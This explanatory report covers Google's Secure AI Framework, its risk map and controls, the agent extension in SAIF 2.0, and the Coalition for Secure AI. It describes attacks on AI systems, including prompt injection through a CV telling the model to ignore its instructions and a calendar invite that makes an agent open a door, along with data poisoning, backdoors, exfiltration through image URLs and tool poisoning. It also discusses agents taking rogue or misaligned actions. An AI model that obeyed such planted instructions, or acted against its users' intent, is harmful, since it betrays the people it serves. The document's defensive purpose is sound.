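# Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF) and its pledge to spread it

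## What Google announced and promised in June 2023

The Secure AI Framework (SAIF) is a set of security practices that Google recommends to organisations that build or use artificial intelligence. Google published it on 8 June 2023 in a blog post, with a one-page summary and a short implementation guide. SiliconANGLE's *Google releases Secure AI Framework to help companies protect AI models* (2023) says that Royal Hansen and Phil Venables, two of Google's security executives, wrote the post. They described six general practices, which Google calls the core elements of SAIF, and listed five steps Google was taking to win support for the framework outside the company. Axios' *Google lays out its vision for securing AI* (2023) reported that day that Google was worried companies were rushing to use AI in their work and leaving security for later, much as people had once rushed onto social media.

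Hansen and Venables called SAIF a "conceptual framework". It is voluntary, and Google set no deadline for adopting it, offered no certification and defined no levels of compliance that an auditor could check. *Building Trust* (2024), a paper on AI security and transparency, groups SAIF with the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards agency NIST (the NIST AI RMF), as guidance for security chiefs who have to fit AI into a wider risk management programme. For developers who want to model the threats to a particular system, it points to more technical material from OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues software weaknesses, and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI. Google's *Why SAIF?*, a page on the framework's present website, describes SAIF as a public version of the framework the company uses internally.

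### The four attacks

Hansen and Venables named four attacks that SAIF should help prevent. In model theft, an intruder copies a private model. In data poisoning, an attacker alters the training data so that the model learns to behave as the attacker wants. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in a model's input so that the model follows them. In the fourth attack, someone extracts confidential training data from the model, for instance by questioning it until it repeats a private record.

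Prompt injection is the least intuitive of these. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a language model to score CVs. An applicant with no access to the recruiter's system adds hidden text to a CV, telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the candidate for interview.

The list has aged fairly well. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which sets out NIST's vocabulary for attacks on AI, includes poisoning, privacy attacks and prompt injection. As the OECD's summary notes, it also covers the security of agents, which are AI systems that take actions through tools. Hansen and Venables did not mention agents in 2023, and Google extended SAIF to them only in October 2025.

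### The six elements

The names below are Google's. The practices come from Google's one-page summary and from the implementation guide, Google's *Secure AI Framework Approach*.

1. *Expand strong security foundations to the AI ecosystem.* An organisation reviews the security controls it already has, works out which of them cover its AI systems and plans for the gaps. It also keeps records of its training data, including who created the data and where they came from.
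2. *Extend detection and response to bring AI into an organization's threat universe.* Security staff monitor what goes into a generative model and what comes out of it, and they extend their incident plans to cases such as a privacy violation by an AI system.
3. *Automate defenses to keep pace with existing and new threats.* Google's example is malware analysis. An AI system reads the code of a malicious program, explains it to an analyst and then writes a YARA rule, a pattern for finding the same code elsewhere. People still make the important decisions.
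4. *Harmonize platform level controls to ensure consistent security across the organization.* The organisation periodically reviews which AI applications it runs and cuts down on overlapping tools and control frameworks.
5. *Adapt controls to adjust mitigations and create faster feedback loops for AI deployment.* A red team, meaning ethical hackers who attack their own side's systems, looks for ways to misuse the model. Its findings then feed into the organisation's defences, and new attacks go into the training data.
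6. *Contextualize AI system risks in surrounding business processes.* The organisation keeps an inventory of its models with a risk profile for each, and protects a model that informs medical or financial decisions more heavily than one that helps with marketing.

Most of this is ordinary security. Venables told Axios on launch day that mature organisations already follow many of these practices in their other departments. Techzine's *Google’s Secure AI Framework democratizes responsible AI use* likewise describes much of it as familiar from conventional software development. Elements 1, 4 and 6 would look normal in a security plan for payroll software, since they come down to reviewing controls, removing duplication and ranking systems by risk. Element 3 gives security teams a new tool for work they already do. Elements 2 and 5 are newer. Element 2 involves monitoring the text a program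 writes for signs of an attack, which few security teams had done before. Element 5 includes retraining a model to fix a weakness, which has no equivalent in maintaining a firewall.

The elements are also very general, as practitioners noticed. In Enterprise Security Tech's *Expert Sound Off* (2023), published the day after the launch, Piyush Pandey, chief executive of the access-management company Pathlock, said that SAIF would need defined controls before it became relevant and people used it. Sounil Yu, security chief at JupiterOne, called it a great start but wanted it to connect existing controls with the ones that AI systems specifically need. Google later provided much of that connection in the SAIF Risk Map, a diagram and catalogue of risks and controls. Some of the 2023 examples have also dated. Under element 4, Google recommended shared services such as Perspective API, its tool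 for scoring abusive comments, which will shut down after 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

Under element 1, Google suggested adapting the defences against SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types a database command into a website form and the database runs it. Google claimed only that these defences, such as cleaning and limiting inputs, would help against prompt injection. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in December 2025 that comparing the two attacks is dangerous. A programmer can make a database treat an input purely as data, so that it never runs as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far. Developers may therefore never fully prevent prompt injection, and David C advises them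 to restrict what the system can do once an attack gets through. Filters for known bad phrases are weak protection, since an attacker can always find another wording.

Google still makes the comparison. Curry and Chuvakin (2026), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, call prompt injection "the new SQL injection", though they mean that attackers find it easy to use. They recommend filtering every input and output, and giving an agent the permissions of the user it acts for, which is much closer to David C's remedy. Anyone applying element 1 today should treat input filtering as one layer of defence and put more weight on limiting what the model can reach.

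### How an organisation is supposed to start

Google's implementation guide sets out four steps for adopting SAIF. First, the organisation decides what it wants AI to do, because the risks depend on the use. A model that summarises an analyst's report raises fewer problems than one that scores consumers for credit, and buying a finished model creates different duties from training one. Second, it assembles a team, for which Google lists nine groups, including security, cloud engineering, legal, privacy and the people who own the business problem. Third, the team gets a primer on how AI models work, so non-technical members can judge the risks too. Fourth, the team applies the six elements in whatever order suits it. Google's website still listed the same four steps in August 2026.

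The guide is useful for deciding who should be involved and what they should ask. It gives little help with choosing between two controls or knowing when a control is good enough.

### Why Google wanted a community

Hansen and Venables argued that a security framework succeeds in the long term only if a community supports and develops it. They offered two precedents from Google's history, one much better than the other.

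The better one is Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), a framework for showing that nobody has tampered with software between source code and release. Google (2023) says it had used an internal version for ten years. It presented the public framework in June 2021 in *Introducing SLSA, an End-to-End Framework for Supply Chain Integrity* (2021), and donated it that year to the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. Version 1.0 appeared seven weeks before SAIF. In the Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Announces SLSA Version 1.0 Release* (2023), IBM and Microsoft describe their contributions, and a GitHub engineer explains how SLSA guided the company's work on securing npm, a very large library of shared code. SLSA gave users a checklist and graded levels to work towards. Google had also paid to spread supply-chain security, through a fund that pays open-source developers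 for security improvements and a team that works only on contributing such improvements to important projects.

The other precedent is BeyondCorp, the system that lets Google's staff work from any network. Google built it because, as Ward and Beyer (2014) explain in *BeyondCorp*, a firewall protects a company only until an intruder gets past it and can then move around inside fairly easily. Hansen and Venables wrote that this work "led to" the principles of zero trust, under which a system checks every request and trusts nobody merely for being on the company network. The dates do not support this. Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020), in *Zero Trust Architecture*, trace the idea to earlier work at the US Department of Defense and to the Jericho Forum in 2004. John Kindervag coined the phrase "zero trust" in 2010 at the research firm Forrester, according to NIST's *Zero Trust Cybersecurity*.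 Google's *A new approach to enterprise security* more modestly calls BeyondCorp the company's own implementation of the zero trust model. BeyondCorp is useful evidence that Google can make somebody else's idea work at scale, but we can learn little from it about how to build a community around a framework.

SLSA is a demanding standard to compare SAIF with because it had a host outside Google, a specification that users could check themselves against, and free tools. SAIF had none of these in June 2023. Hansen and Venables presented their five steps as the beginning of the work.

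### The five steps and how to check them

Hansen and Venables introduced the list by saying that Google was "already taking" the five steps. This makes the list harder to check than it looks, because Google promised little more than to continue what it said it was already doing.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) faced a similar problem in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, which examines eight commitments that Google and other AI companies made to the US government, most of them in 2023. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored 16 companies based on the companies' own public disclosures. The average score was 53%. They recommend that each commitment state its goal and what evidence would show it had been fulfilled, and that companies report what they did, partly so that outsiders can tell whether the commitment changed anything.

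Google's five steps do not specify such evidence, so a reader has to supply the tests. Three are enough here: whether Google did what it named (an act), whether it published something usable as a result (an output), and whether people outside Google use it (uptake). For example, a workshop for hospitals is an act, and a guide published afterwards is an output. If a hospital then changes how it vets AI suppliers, that is uptake. Google can pass the first two tests on its own, but uptake depends on other people, so Google could do everything it promised and still achieve very little.

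| Step | Act | Output | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Industry support and standards | Google announces partners and contributors, and its staff work on the standards | A public list of partners; comments or text that Google contributed | Partners apply or extend SAIF; standards bodies adopt Google's points |
| 2. Work with customers and governments | Google advises them and runs workshops for practitioners | Guides to secure deployment that anyone can read | Organisations change how they assess AI risks |
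| 3. Threat intelligence | Google's analysts share what they learn about attacks involving AI | Public reports detailed enough to act on | Defenders elsewhere use the findings |
| 4. Bug bounties | Google extends its reward programmes to AI | Public rules on which AI flaws qualify | Outside researchers report AI flaws and earn rewards |
| 5. Secure products and open-source tools | Google delivers products with partners and releases tools | Several open-source tools that put SAIF elements into practice | Developers outside Google run the tools |

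In Step 1, Google made one promise that could clearly fail, which was to announce "key partners and contributors in the coming months", a phrase that could cover about a year at most. Its other promises in this step are harder to test. Google spoke of "continued" engagement to help develop the NIST AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, an international AI management standard to which organisations can be certified. It also said it would help update two older security standards, the NIST Cybersecurity Framework and ISO/IEC 27001, to suit AI and agree with the SAIF elements. A large technology company would probably join such work anyway, so attendance proves little. A passage in a finished standard that could be traced to Google would be stronger evidence.

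Google could hardly fail at Step 2, because it gave no number of workshops, named no government, and already advises customers on security as part of selling cloud services. The step is also hard to verify, since a private workshop may leave no public trace. Wang and colleagues gave a zero wherever they found insufficient public evidence, but acknowledged that a company might have kept its word without publicizing it. Likewise, a lack of public evidence for Step 2 would not prove that Google broke its promise.

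In step 3, Google promised insights on "cyber activity involving AI systems" from teams such as Mandiant, the incident-response firm it had bought in 2022, and its Threat Analysis Group (TAG), which tracks state-backed hackers. This wording is loose in a different way, because it covers both attacks on AI systems, which are SAIF's subject, and criminals' use of chatbots to write phishing emails. A report on phishing would satisfy that wording without helping anyone protect a model. Both teams already published research as part of their normal work, so a useful test is whether they reported on the four attacks that SAIF names.

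Step 4 is easier to check because a bug bounty, which pays outsiders who find and report flaws, has written rules that anyone can compare before and after June 2023. What counts as a flaw in an AI system was far from settled at the time. John Bambenek, a threat researcher at the security company Netenrich, told Enterprise Security Tech that nobody really knew yet what penetration testing of AI looked like. Good rules would therefore be a contribution. Any later expansion would be hard to credit to the SAIF pledge alone, because in July 2023 Google also signed the White House commitments, one of which encourages companies to offer bounties for outside reports of vulnerabilities.

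In Step 5, Google promised to keep delivering secure AI products with partners such as GitLab, which makes tools for software developers, and the data-protection company Cohesity. This was a safe promise because Google could meet it by honouring contracts it had already signed. Google Cloud (2023) had announced its GitLab deal on 2 May, five weeks before SAIF, and GitLab (2023) dated the relationship to 2018. Google also made a riskier promise to "soon publish several open source tools" to help put the SAIF elements into practice. "Several" ought to mean at least three, and "soon" should mean sooner than the year allowed for the partners. The tools also have to serve SAIF, so an unrelated security program released in the same period would not count.

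## How to use the SAIF Risk Map

The SAIF Risk Map is a diagram of how an organisation builds an AI model and puts it into a product, with a catalogue of 15 security risks and 24 controls. The map was online by 24 October 2024, when Adkins and Venables (2024) pointed readers to the interactive version in *SAIF Risk Assessment*. They also announced a questionnaire, on the same new website, that gives users a checklist for their own AI systems.

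### The parts of the map

The map has four areas: data, infrastructure, model and application. Google's *SAIF risk map components* lists what each contains. The data area covers everything from the original sources to the final training set. Infrastructure includes the code, the training process, storage and the systems that run the finished model. The model area contains the model and whatever checks its inputs and outputs. The application area contains the product that people use and the tools or extra models it calls on. Google labels these tools and extra models "agents", although elsewhere on its site an agent is the AI system that calls them.

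The bottom half of the diagram is mainly for model creators, who train models, and the top half for model consumers, who build products on them. According to Google's *SAIF Map*, anyone who fine-tunes a model counts as a creator. A company that buys a model and trains it further on its own records therefore has to read both halves.

Google's *SAIF Risk Map* marks where a person, process or system can let each risk in ("introduced"), where someone can notice it or run into it ("exposed"), and where an organisation can reduce it ("mitigated"). The table below groups the risks by the area where each mainly arises, and its last column comes from Google's *Risks*. Some risks cross areas. For example, an attacker can poison data in storage, which is part of infrastructure.

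| Area | Risk | What goes wrong | Who can reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Data poisoning | An attacker alters training data to change the model's behaviour | Creators |
| Data | Unauthorized training data | The model learns from data that nobody had permission to use | Creators |
| Data | Excessive data handling | A company keeps, uses or shares user data beyond what policy allows | Creators |
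| Infrastructure | Model source tampering | Someone alters the model's code or its weights (the numbers it learned in training) | Creators |
| Infrastructure | Model exfiltration | Someone steals the model | Both |
| Infrastructure | Model deployment tampering | Someone alters the systems that run the model | Both |
| Model | Prompt injection | Instructions planted in the input take over the model | Both |
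| Model | Model evasion | Small changes to an input produce a wrong answer, as when stickers disguise a stop sign | Both |
| Model | Sensitive data disclosure | The model reveals private data from its training or from users | Both |
| Model | Inferred sensitive data | The model works out private facts that were not in its training data | Both |
| Model | Insecure model output | Unchecked output, such as a link to malware, reaches a user or another program | Consumers |
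| Application | Denial of ML service | Too many queries, or very costly ones, make the model unavailable | Consumers |
| Application | Model reverse engineering | Someone rebuilds the model from its answers | Consumers |
| Application | Insecure integrated component | A flaw in a plugin or connected program lets an attacker in | Consumers |
| Application | Rogue actions | An agent does something its user did not intend | Consumers |

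All four attacks that Google named in 2023 are here, with the extraction of training data now part of sensitive data disclosure.

### Tracing two risks

Data poisoning can start before a company has collected any data. Many models learn from text copied off the web, so an attacker can edit a public source and wait for someone to copy it. Google cites research showing that this can cost very little. An insider can also alter the data in storage or during training. Staff may notice when they filter the data or evaluate the model. If they don't, the finished model gives wrong or malicious answers. Backdoors are harder to spot, because the model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears.

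Google therefore places the remedies early in development. A model creator cleans the training data, restricts access to them, keeps an inventory, checks that nobody has altered anything and uses tools with safe default settings. *Implementing Secure AI Framework Controls in Google Cloud* (Curry and Beanish, 2025) suggests automatic alerts for when the distribution of values shifts or the number of blank entries jumps. A small, careful attack might not trigger these alerts. A company that only rents access to a model can do almost none of this and has to rely on its supplier.

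Rogue actions arise at the other end of the map, when a developer connects a model to tools, such as one that sends email. The risk becomes visible in use, when the model's output sets off an action nobody wanted. This can happen long after the attack. In an example from Google's *Focus on Agents*, an attacker hides a rule in a calendar invitation, and the agent later opens the user's front door when the user says an unrelated word. The risk can be reduced by checking output before it reaches a tool, giving the agent as few permissions as possible and involving a person. Google assigns this risk to model consumers, so a company that buys a model cannot leave it to the supplier.

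### The 24 controls

Google's *Controls* sorts the controls into six groups and marks who can carry out each one.

| Group | Controls | Who |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Privacy-enhancing technologies; training data management; training data sanitization; user data management | Creators; both for user data management |
| Infrastructure | Model and data inventory; access controls; integrity management; secure-by-default tools | Creators, and consumers that store models themselves |
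| Model | Input validation; output validation; adversarial training and testing | Both |
| Application | Application access management; user transparency and controls; agent user control; agent permissions; agent observability | Consumers |
| Assurance | Red teaming; vulnerability management; threat detection; incident response | Both |
| Governance | User policies and education; internal policies and education; product governance; risk governance | Both; consumers only for user policies |

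Google links each of the 16 controls in the first four groups to particular risks. The eight assurance and governance controls apply across the risks, so the risk catalogue does not show them under individual risks. A team that works only from the controls listed under a risk will miss them.

### A worked example

Suppose a firm buys access to a model and builds an agent that reads employees' email, drafts replies and sends them. Nobody at the firm has tested the agent by attacking it.

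Google's *Risk Self Assessment* has 13 questions. The opening one asks how the organisation uses generative AI, and the other twelve are yes-or-no questions about its data, access controls, software and testing. Google does not collect the answers, so the firm can be candid. Two of its answers matter most here:

- It does not do adversarial testing and training. Google lists this question under prompt injection, model evasion, sensitive data disclosure, inferred sensitive data and insecure model output.
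- It builds an agent that acts on behalf of users. Google lists this question under prompt injection, sensitive data disclosure and rogue actions.

Together the two answers are relevant to six of the 15 risks. The firm should treat these six as a starting point, because Google does not explain how the tool combines several answers about one risk. For instance, the result for sensitive data disclosure also depends on the answers to two questions about how the firm handles user data.

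Next the firm looks up each risk. For rogue actions, Google lists four controls:

1. *Agent permissions.* The agent gets only the tools it needs, and fewer still when the task is simple. An agent summarising a message has no reason to be able to send one. If many employees share the agent, Curry and Beanish recommend that it pass each user's own credentials to every tool, which would stop it from opening a colleague's mailbox.
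2. *Agent user control.* The user approves anything the agent does that changes data or acts on the user's behalf. Taken literally, this means approving every email.
3. *Output validation.* Software checks what the agent has written before anything leaves the firm. It should look closely at links and images, because a manipulated agent can hide private data in an image's web address, and the data leak when a program loads the image.
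4. *Agent observability.* The firm logs the agent's actions, its use of tools and its reasoning. A log will not stop a bad email, but it will help the firm find out why the agent sent it.

The firm should also look up prompt injection, for which Google lists quite different controls. These are input validation, output validation, and adversarial training and testing, and none of them limits what the agent can reach. Agent permissions, the control that best fits David C's advice to restrict the damage, appears under rogue actions, so it helps to look up both the attack and the harm it could cause.

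Google also has a shorter questionnaire for agents, the *Agent Risk Self Assessment*. Its seven questions include whether the agent has its own identity with narrow credentials and whether anything screens its inputs and outputs. It suits the email agent better than the general questionnaire. Unfortunately, under the question about testing for prompt injection, Google repeats the question instead of giving advice, which this firm needs because it has neglected testing.

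### What SAIF 2.0 added

On 6 October 2025, *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced SAIF 2.0, which extends the framework to agents. Three weeks earlier, Google had donated the map's data to the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project.

The main addition is a second map, which follows a request through an agent in four stages. First the agent takes in the user's instructions and other material, such as an open document. A reasoning core of one or more models then plans what to do, often revising the plan as results come in. The third stage, orchestration, covers the agent's memory, its tools and the documents it consults. Finally, the application displays the result.

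Attackers can exploit each stage. The agent can treat text from a document as a command, and every round of planning is another chance for hidden instructions to take effect. A malicious note saved in memory can influence an unrelated task weeks later. If an application displays the agent's output without cleaning it, code in that output may run in the user's browser.

This map covers only two of the 15 risks, sensitive data disclosure and rogue actions. It has three controls: agent user control, agent permissions and agent observability, which Google labels as new. Each corresponds to a principle from Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025), in *Google’s Approach for Secure AI Agents*, a white paper that came out in May 2025:

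1. *Human controllers.* An agent answers to specific people, and the system can tell their instructions apart from everything else the agent reads. It asks for confirmation before a critical or irreversible step, such as a large payment.
2. *Limited powers.* An agent's permissions fit its purpose and the current task. A research agent cannot touch bank accounts, and a general-purpose agent cannot delete files while it is helping with a short story. No agent can extend its own permissions.
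3. *Observable actions.* Secure logs record what the agent received, which tools it used and what it produced, and if possible the reasoning in between.

The white paper is less strict than the controls page, requiring approval only for critical or irreversible actions. For the email agent, a sensible compromise might be to require approval for messages sent outside the company, because they can't be recalled.

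The first principle is the hardest to satisfy because language models still mix instructions with data, as Díaz and colleagues acknowledge. They recommend combining fixed limits in ordinary software with defences that rely on a model's judgement. Fixed limits alone are too blunt for a versatile agent, but a model is too easy to manipulate for its judgement to be the only defence.

The second principle may sound obvious, and *Google's approach to AI Agents*, a review on the threat-modelling blog Shostack + Friends, teases Google for announcing it. But the review adds that nobody seems to have said the same about the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools.

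### What counts as a rogue action

Google divides rogue actions into accidental and malicious ones. Accidental actions come from mistakes in planning, reasoning or reading the surroundings, as when an agent emails the wrong person named Mike. Malicious actions come from an attacker who manipulates the agent. Google mostly doesn't use "rogue" to mean a model that pursues its own aims.

Google says that the accidental kind is "sometimes known as misalignment", which is likely to confuse people. The Shostack + Friends reviewer points out that Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, has elsewhere defined misalignment as an AI system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent. An agent that picks the wrong Mike does not fit that definition, because it has not knowingly caused harm. The reviewer also asks whether the traveller's, the company's or society's intent counts when a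 travel company builds an agent on Google's model.

Google defines rogue actions broadly, as any unintended action by an agent. That definition would cover a model that deliberately worked against its developer, but neither of the causes Google describes would. Some controls, such as tight permissions, would still help because they restrict an agent whatever its reasons. Approval and reasoning logs would be less dependable, since both rely partly on what the agent reports about itself. A team worried about deliberate misbehaviour would need tests designed to catch it, and none of the 24 controls describes one.

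### Where a user can go wrong

The self-assessment does not estimate how likely a risk is, how much harm it would do or what a control would cost, so it gives the email firm a list of six risks without ranking them.

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026), in *STRIDE-AI*, offer one way to rank the risks. They score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two, counting 20 or more as critical. They tried this on a chatbot that read customers' emails, similar to the example above. Prompt injection scored 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact, giving it a critical score of 20. Their 50 attack prompts, each run three times, succeeded 80% of the time. After they stripped formatting from incoming text and marked the emails off from the chatbot's instructions, the success rate fell to 15% and they lowered the score to 10.

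The researchers acknowledge that these scores depend heavily on the analyst's judgement, and they tested only one chatbot in a sandbox. But the method does make a team decide what to fix first. The result also supports David C's advice, because 15% is a high success rate when an attacker can send unlimited emails.

Some of the self-assessment's questions are hard to answer with a yes or no. Several refer to "robust" controls without defining the word, so two firms with identical security could answer differently. The question about adversarial work covers both testing and training. A firm that rents its model can test it thoroughly but may be unable to train it, so it has to guess whether to answer yes or no.

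Google's own pages also disagree with one another, most clearly on insecure model output. The map's tour and the risk catalogue both recommend output validation for this risk, but on 5 December 2026 the controls page still listed only adversarial training and testing. This is probably an oversight, because Curry and Beanish do link output validation to the risk in their paper for Google Cloud customers. Even so, a team that worked only from the controls page might test its model carefully and never check the emails the model sends. The general self-assessment wouldn't reveal the gap either, since its only question on insecure model output is about adversarial testing.

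The risk catalogue and the controls page also differ in smaller ways. The catalogue omits agent observability from the controls for rogue actions. It also says only model creators can reduce excessive data handling, while the controls page gives model consumers two controls for it. It is safest to look up a risk on both pages and use every control that either lists.

### Whether SAIF depends on Google's products

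Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz describe SAIF as "tied to proprietary infrastructure" and list its main limitation as "Vendor-specific". They give no argument for this, and the only SAIF source they cite is Google's 2023 page.

The controls themselves do not support the charge. Google calls them "technology-agnostic", and none of the 24 names a Google product. A firm can minimise access to model weights, or require an agent to ask the user before acting, on any company's cloud or on its own servers.

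The objection applies more strongly to instructions. On its website, Google usually describes a control in a sentence or two, giving the goal but not how to achieve it. Curry and Beanish give the detailed explanation in their paper for Google Cloud customers. Curry and Chuvakin (2025) announced the paper on 8 December 2025 in a post with the same title, *Implementing Secure AI Framework Controls in Google Cloud*, and said that customers had asked for more detailed guidance on putting SAIF into practice. For each control, the paper separates what Google already does from what the customer should consider adding. That division is useful, and the Shostack + Friends reviewer had wanted Google's agent white paper to be clearer about who has to do what.

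The additions are mostly Google products. For input validation, Curry and Beanish suggest Model Armor to screen prompts and responses, a second Gemini model as a guard, and Apigee to manage traffic to a model. For red teaming, they suggest Mandiant's paid service. Google Cloud also uses the free self-assessment as a sales channel, inviting people who have completed it to address the risks in their report with Google Cloud products.

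Some of the paper would help a firm that uses another cloud provider. Model Armor can screen other companies' models, and the advice about passing on a user's credentials relies on OAuth 2.0, an open standard for granting access. But for most controls, the firm would have to find equivalent products itself. It can use the Risk Map to decide what to protect and who should protect it, but it will need another source for the technical setup.

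## What the Coalition for Secure AI is and what it has produced

Google named its partners on 18 July 2024, thirteen months after promising to do so "in the coming months". They had joined Google in founding the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a new organisation that publishes free guidance on protecting AI systems. OASIS Open (2024) listed 14 founding companies: Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, NVIDIA, PayPal, Amazon, Anthropic, Cisco, Chainguard, Cohere, GenLab, OpenAI and Wiz. Several of them compete directly with Google in cloud computing or AI models.

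Even on a generous reading of that phrase, the announcement was about a month late. But Adkins and Venables (2024) wrote in *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations* that Google had spent the past year assembling the coalition, so the company had at least started work soon after the pledge.

### How CoSAI works

OASIS Open, a non-profit consortium for open standards and open-source projects, hosts CoSAI. Companies pay to sponsor it. According to CoSAI's *Mission and Scope*, each sponsor has one vote on a governing board, which controls the budget and approves official publications. A technical committee advises the board, oversees the workstreams (the standing groups that write the guidance) and also has one vote on the board. Anyone, including independent researchers, can contribute to the technical work for free after signing a licence agreement.

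CoSAI's GitHub page lists David LaBianca of Google and Omar Santos of Cisco as co-chairs of the board, and J.R. Rao of IBM and Akila Srinivasan of Anthropic as co-chairs of the technical committee. The board may have changed since, as CoSAI's *Leadership Team* listed Amanda Walker in Google's seat and only Santos as a co-chair in November 2026. Google has one vote on a board of about 44 organisations, so it cannot dictate what CoSAI publishes.

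### The charter and its deadlines

CoSAI's charter limits the project to security risks specific to AI, such as model theft, data poisoning and prompt injection. It excludes content safety, which covers misinformation, hallucinations, abusive content, bias, and the use of models to write malware or phishing emails.

The charter also describes SAIF as separate from CoSAI and leaves it to Google whether to contribute any of it. Google's launch post gave a different impression: its subtitle said the new forum would "leverage Google's Secure AI Framework". The charter is the better guide to what the founders agreed to. A company could join CoSAI without endorsing SAIF or using it, so a founding member has not necessarily adopted SAIF.

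The founders planned for each of the three original workstreams to survey its field in a paper by the end of 2024, and for a media event to publicise the findings by the end of March 2025. The board approved the supply-chain paper, CoSAI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain, V 1.0* (2025), on 12 June 2025, more than five months late. OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Marks First Anniversary with New Principles* (2025) presented the defenders' paper in July. Neither that release nor the list of second-year publications in CoSAI (2026) mentions a survey from the governance workstream. The media event could not have happened on time as planned, because there were no papers yet to publicise.

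### The four workstreams

CoSAI added a fourth workstream, on agents, in June 2025. The table lists each workstream's purpose and main publications up to October 2026.

| Workstream | Purpose | Main publications |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Software supply chain security | Tracing where a model came from and whether anyone has altered it | Supply-chain survey (June 2025); *Signing ML Artifacts* (September 2025); Artifact Integrity Maturity Model (October 2026) |
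| 2. Preparing defenders | Helping security teams decide what to invest in and how to respond to attacks | Defenders' survey (July 2025); AI Incident Response Framework (October 2025); AI Shared Responsibility Framework (May 2026); Zero Trust for AI Systems (September 2026) |
| 3. AI security risk governance | Cataloguing risks and controls, with a checklist and scorecard | CoSAI Risk Map (September 2025) |
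| 4. Secure design for agents | Finding safe ways to build agents | Model Context Protocol Security (January 2026; second version September 2026) |

The technical committee also issued principles in July 2025 that require agents to be "Human-governed and Accountable", "Bounded and Resilient", and "Transparent and Verifiable". These closely match the three principles in Google's white paper from two months earlier, which were human controllers, limited powers and observable actions. Google probably influenced the wording, since it co-chaired the board, but other security experts could have arrived at much the same list.

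### Signing model files

Many companies download models from public hubs. Anyone who can alter the files before they arrive can change how the model behaves. CoSAI proposes that developers digitally sign the files and that recipients check the signature before loading them. The check fails if even one of the model's weights has been changed.

OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025) describes three stages of adoption:

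1. The developer signs the model, so that users can detect unauthorised changes.
2. Each later party adds a signature linked to the earlier ones. If a company fine-tunes a public model, its customers can trace the result back to the original.
3. The signer attaches statements about the model in a standard format, and the user's systems apply rules to them automatically, for instance by refusing any model that lacks a required statement.

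Checking a model's signature matters as much as signing it. CoSAI introduced its maturity model in October 2026 with the example of a team that deploys a fine-tuned model from a public hub to production. The model is unsigned, and the team has no step for rejecting unsigned models.

A signature shows who signed the files and that nobody has changed them since, but a developer who unknowingly trains on poisoned data will still produce a poisoned model with a valid signature. Of the risks on Google's map, signing protects against model source tampering but does little about data poisoning.

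### Securing the Model Context Protocol

A developer connects a model to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) by running a program called an MCP server, which lets the model do things such as search a database or send a message. CoSAI's index of posts under the name *Mary Beth Minto* includes an account of the first MCP paper, which sorted nearly forty threats into twelve categories and recommended controls.

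One of the threats is tool poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a tool or its description so that the model misuses it. Another is credential theft, in which an attacker steals the keys an agent uses to log in to other systems. A third is the confused deputy attack, in which someone with few permissions tricks a program with more permissions into acting for them. CoSAI's guidance also covers malicious code in the software an MCP server depends on, and isolating a running server to limit the damage if it is compromised.

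When Anthropic's security chief, Jason Clinton, and a colleague presented the paper at the RSAC security conference in 2026, most of the questions were about identity and permission. These are hard to manage when a request passes through several programs. An employee might ask an agent for a report, and that agent might call a second agent, which calls an MCP server, which queries a database. If every program logs in with its own broad credentials, the database has no way to check whether the employee is allowed to see the data. CoSAI described the second version of the paper, from September 2026, as something organisations could audit their systems against.

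That month CoSAI also published its zero trust paper, which requires the decision to allow an action to be made outside the model. For the email agent described earlier, the mail server would check the employee's permissions itself instead of relying on the agent to determine what is allowed. David C's advice leads to the same design.

### Deciding who is responsible

CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) addresses the problem that when an AI product fails, the model maker, the cloud provider and the application developer can all blame one another. It divides an AI system into five layers (business and usage, information, application, platform, and model provider) and asks organisations to name exactly one accountable party for each component.

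Its main example is a customer-service chatbot that leaks personal data after a prompt injection. The model provider is responsible for the model's weakness to such attacks and for documenting it. The cloud provider is responsible for keeping customers' systems separate, and the application developer for checking inputs and limiting which data the chatbot can reach. The organisation that deployed it is responsible for classifying its own data and having an incident plan.

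A practitioner starts by listing every AI system and supplier and marking where nobody is clearly responsible. CoSAI allows 30 days for this planning, then 90 days to set up a committee, rewrite supplier contracts and test the arrangements. The contracts are due in the first month of the 90 days, which looks optimistic for a small firm that has to accept a large model provider's standard terms. Asking suppliers for evidence is more achievable, and CoSAI lists what each kind should provide, including red-team results from a model provider and a summary of penetration tests from a cloud provider.

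The framework also grades agents by autonomy, from level 0, where the system only provides information, to level 5, where people review its decisions afterwards. If employees approve every message, the email agent is at level 2. The application developer, here the firm, is then accountable for the agent's behaviour and should test every quarter that people can override it. At level 4, where people step in only for exceptions, CoSAI wants the firm to test the agent's off switch every month or after each deployment.

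CoSAI breaks its own rule of one accountable party. At levels 4 and 5, the developer and the supplier of the agent platform share accountability for the agent's behaviour, which makes blame harder to assign just as the agent gets more freedom. The table of evidence also lists two accountable parties for three of the five layers. CoSAI leaves penalties to the law and to contracts, so a firm that wants a supplier to pay for a failure must put that in the contract. The document is still useful as a list of questions to settle before something goes wrong.

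### Whether any of this is a standard

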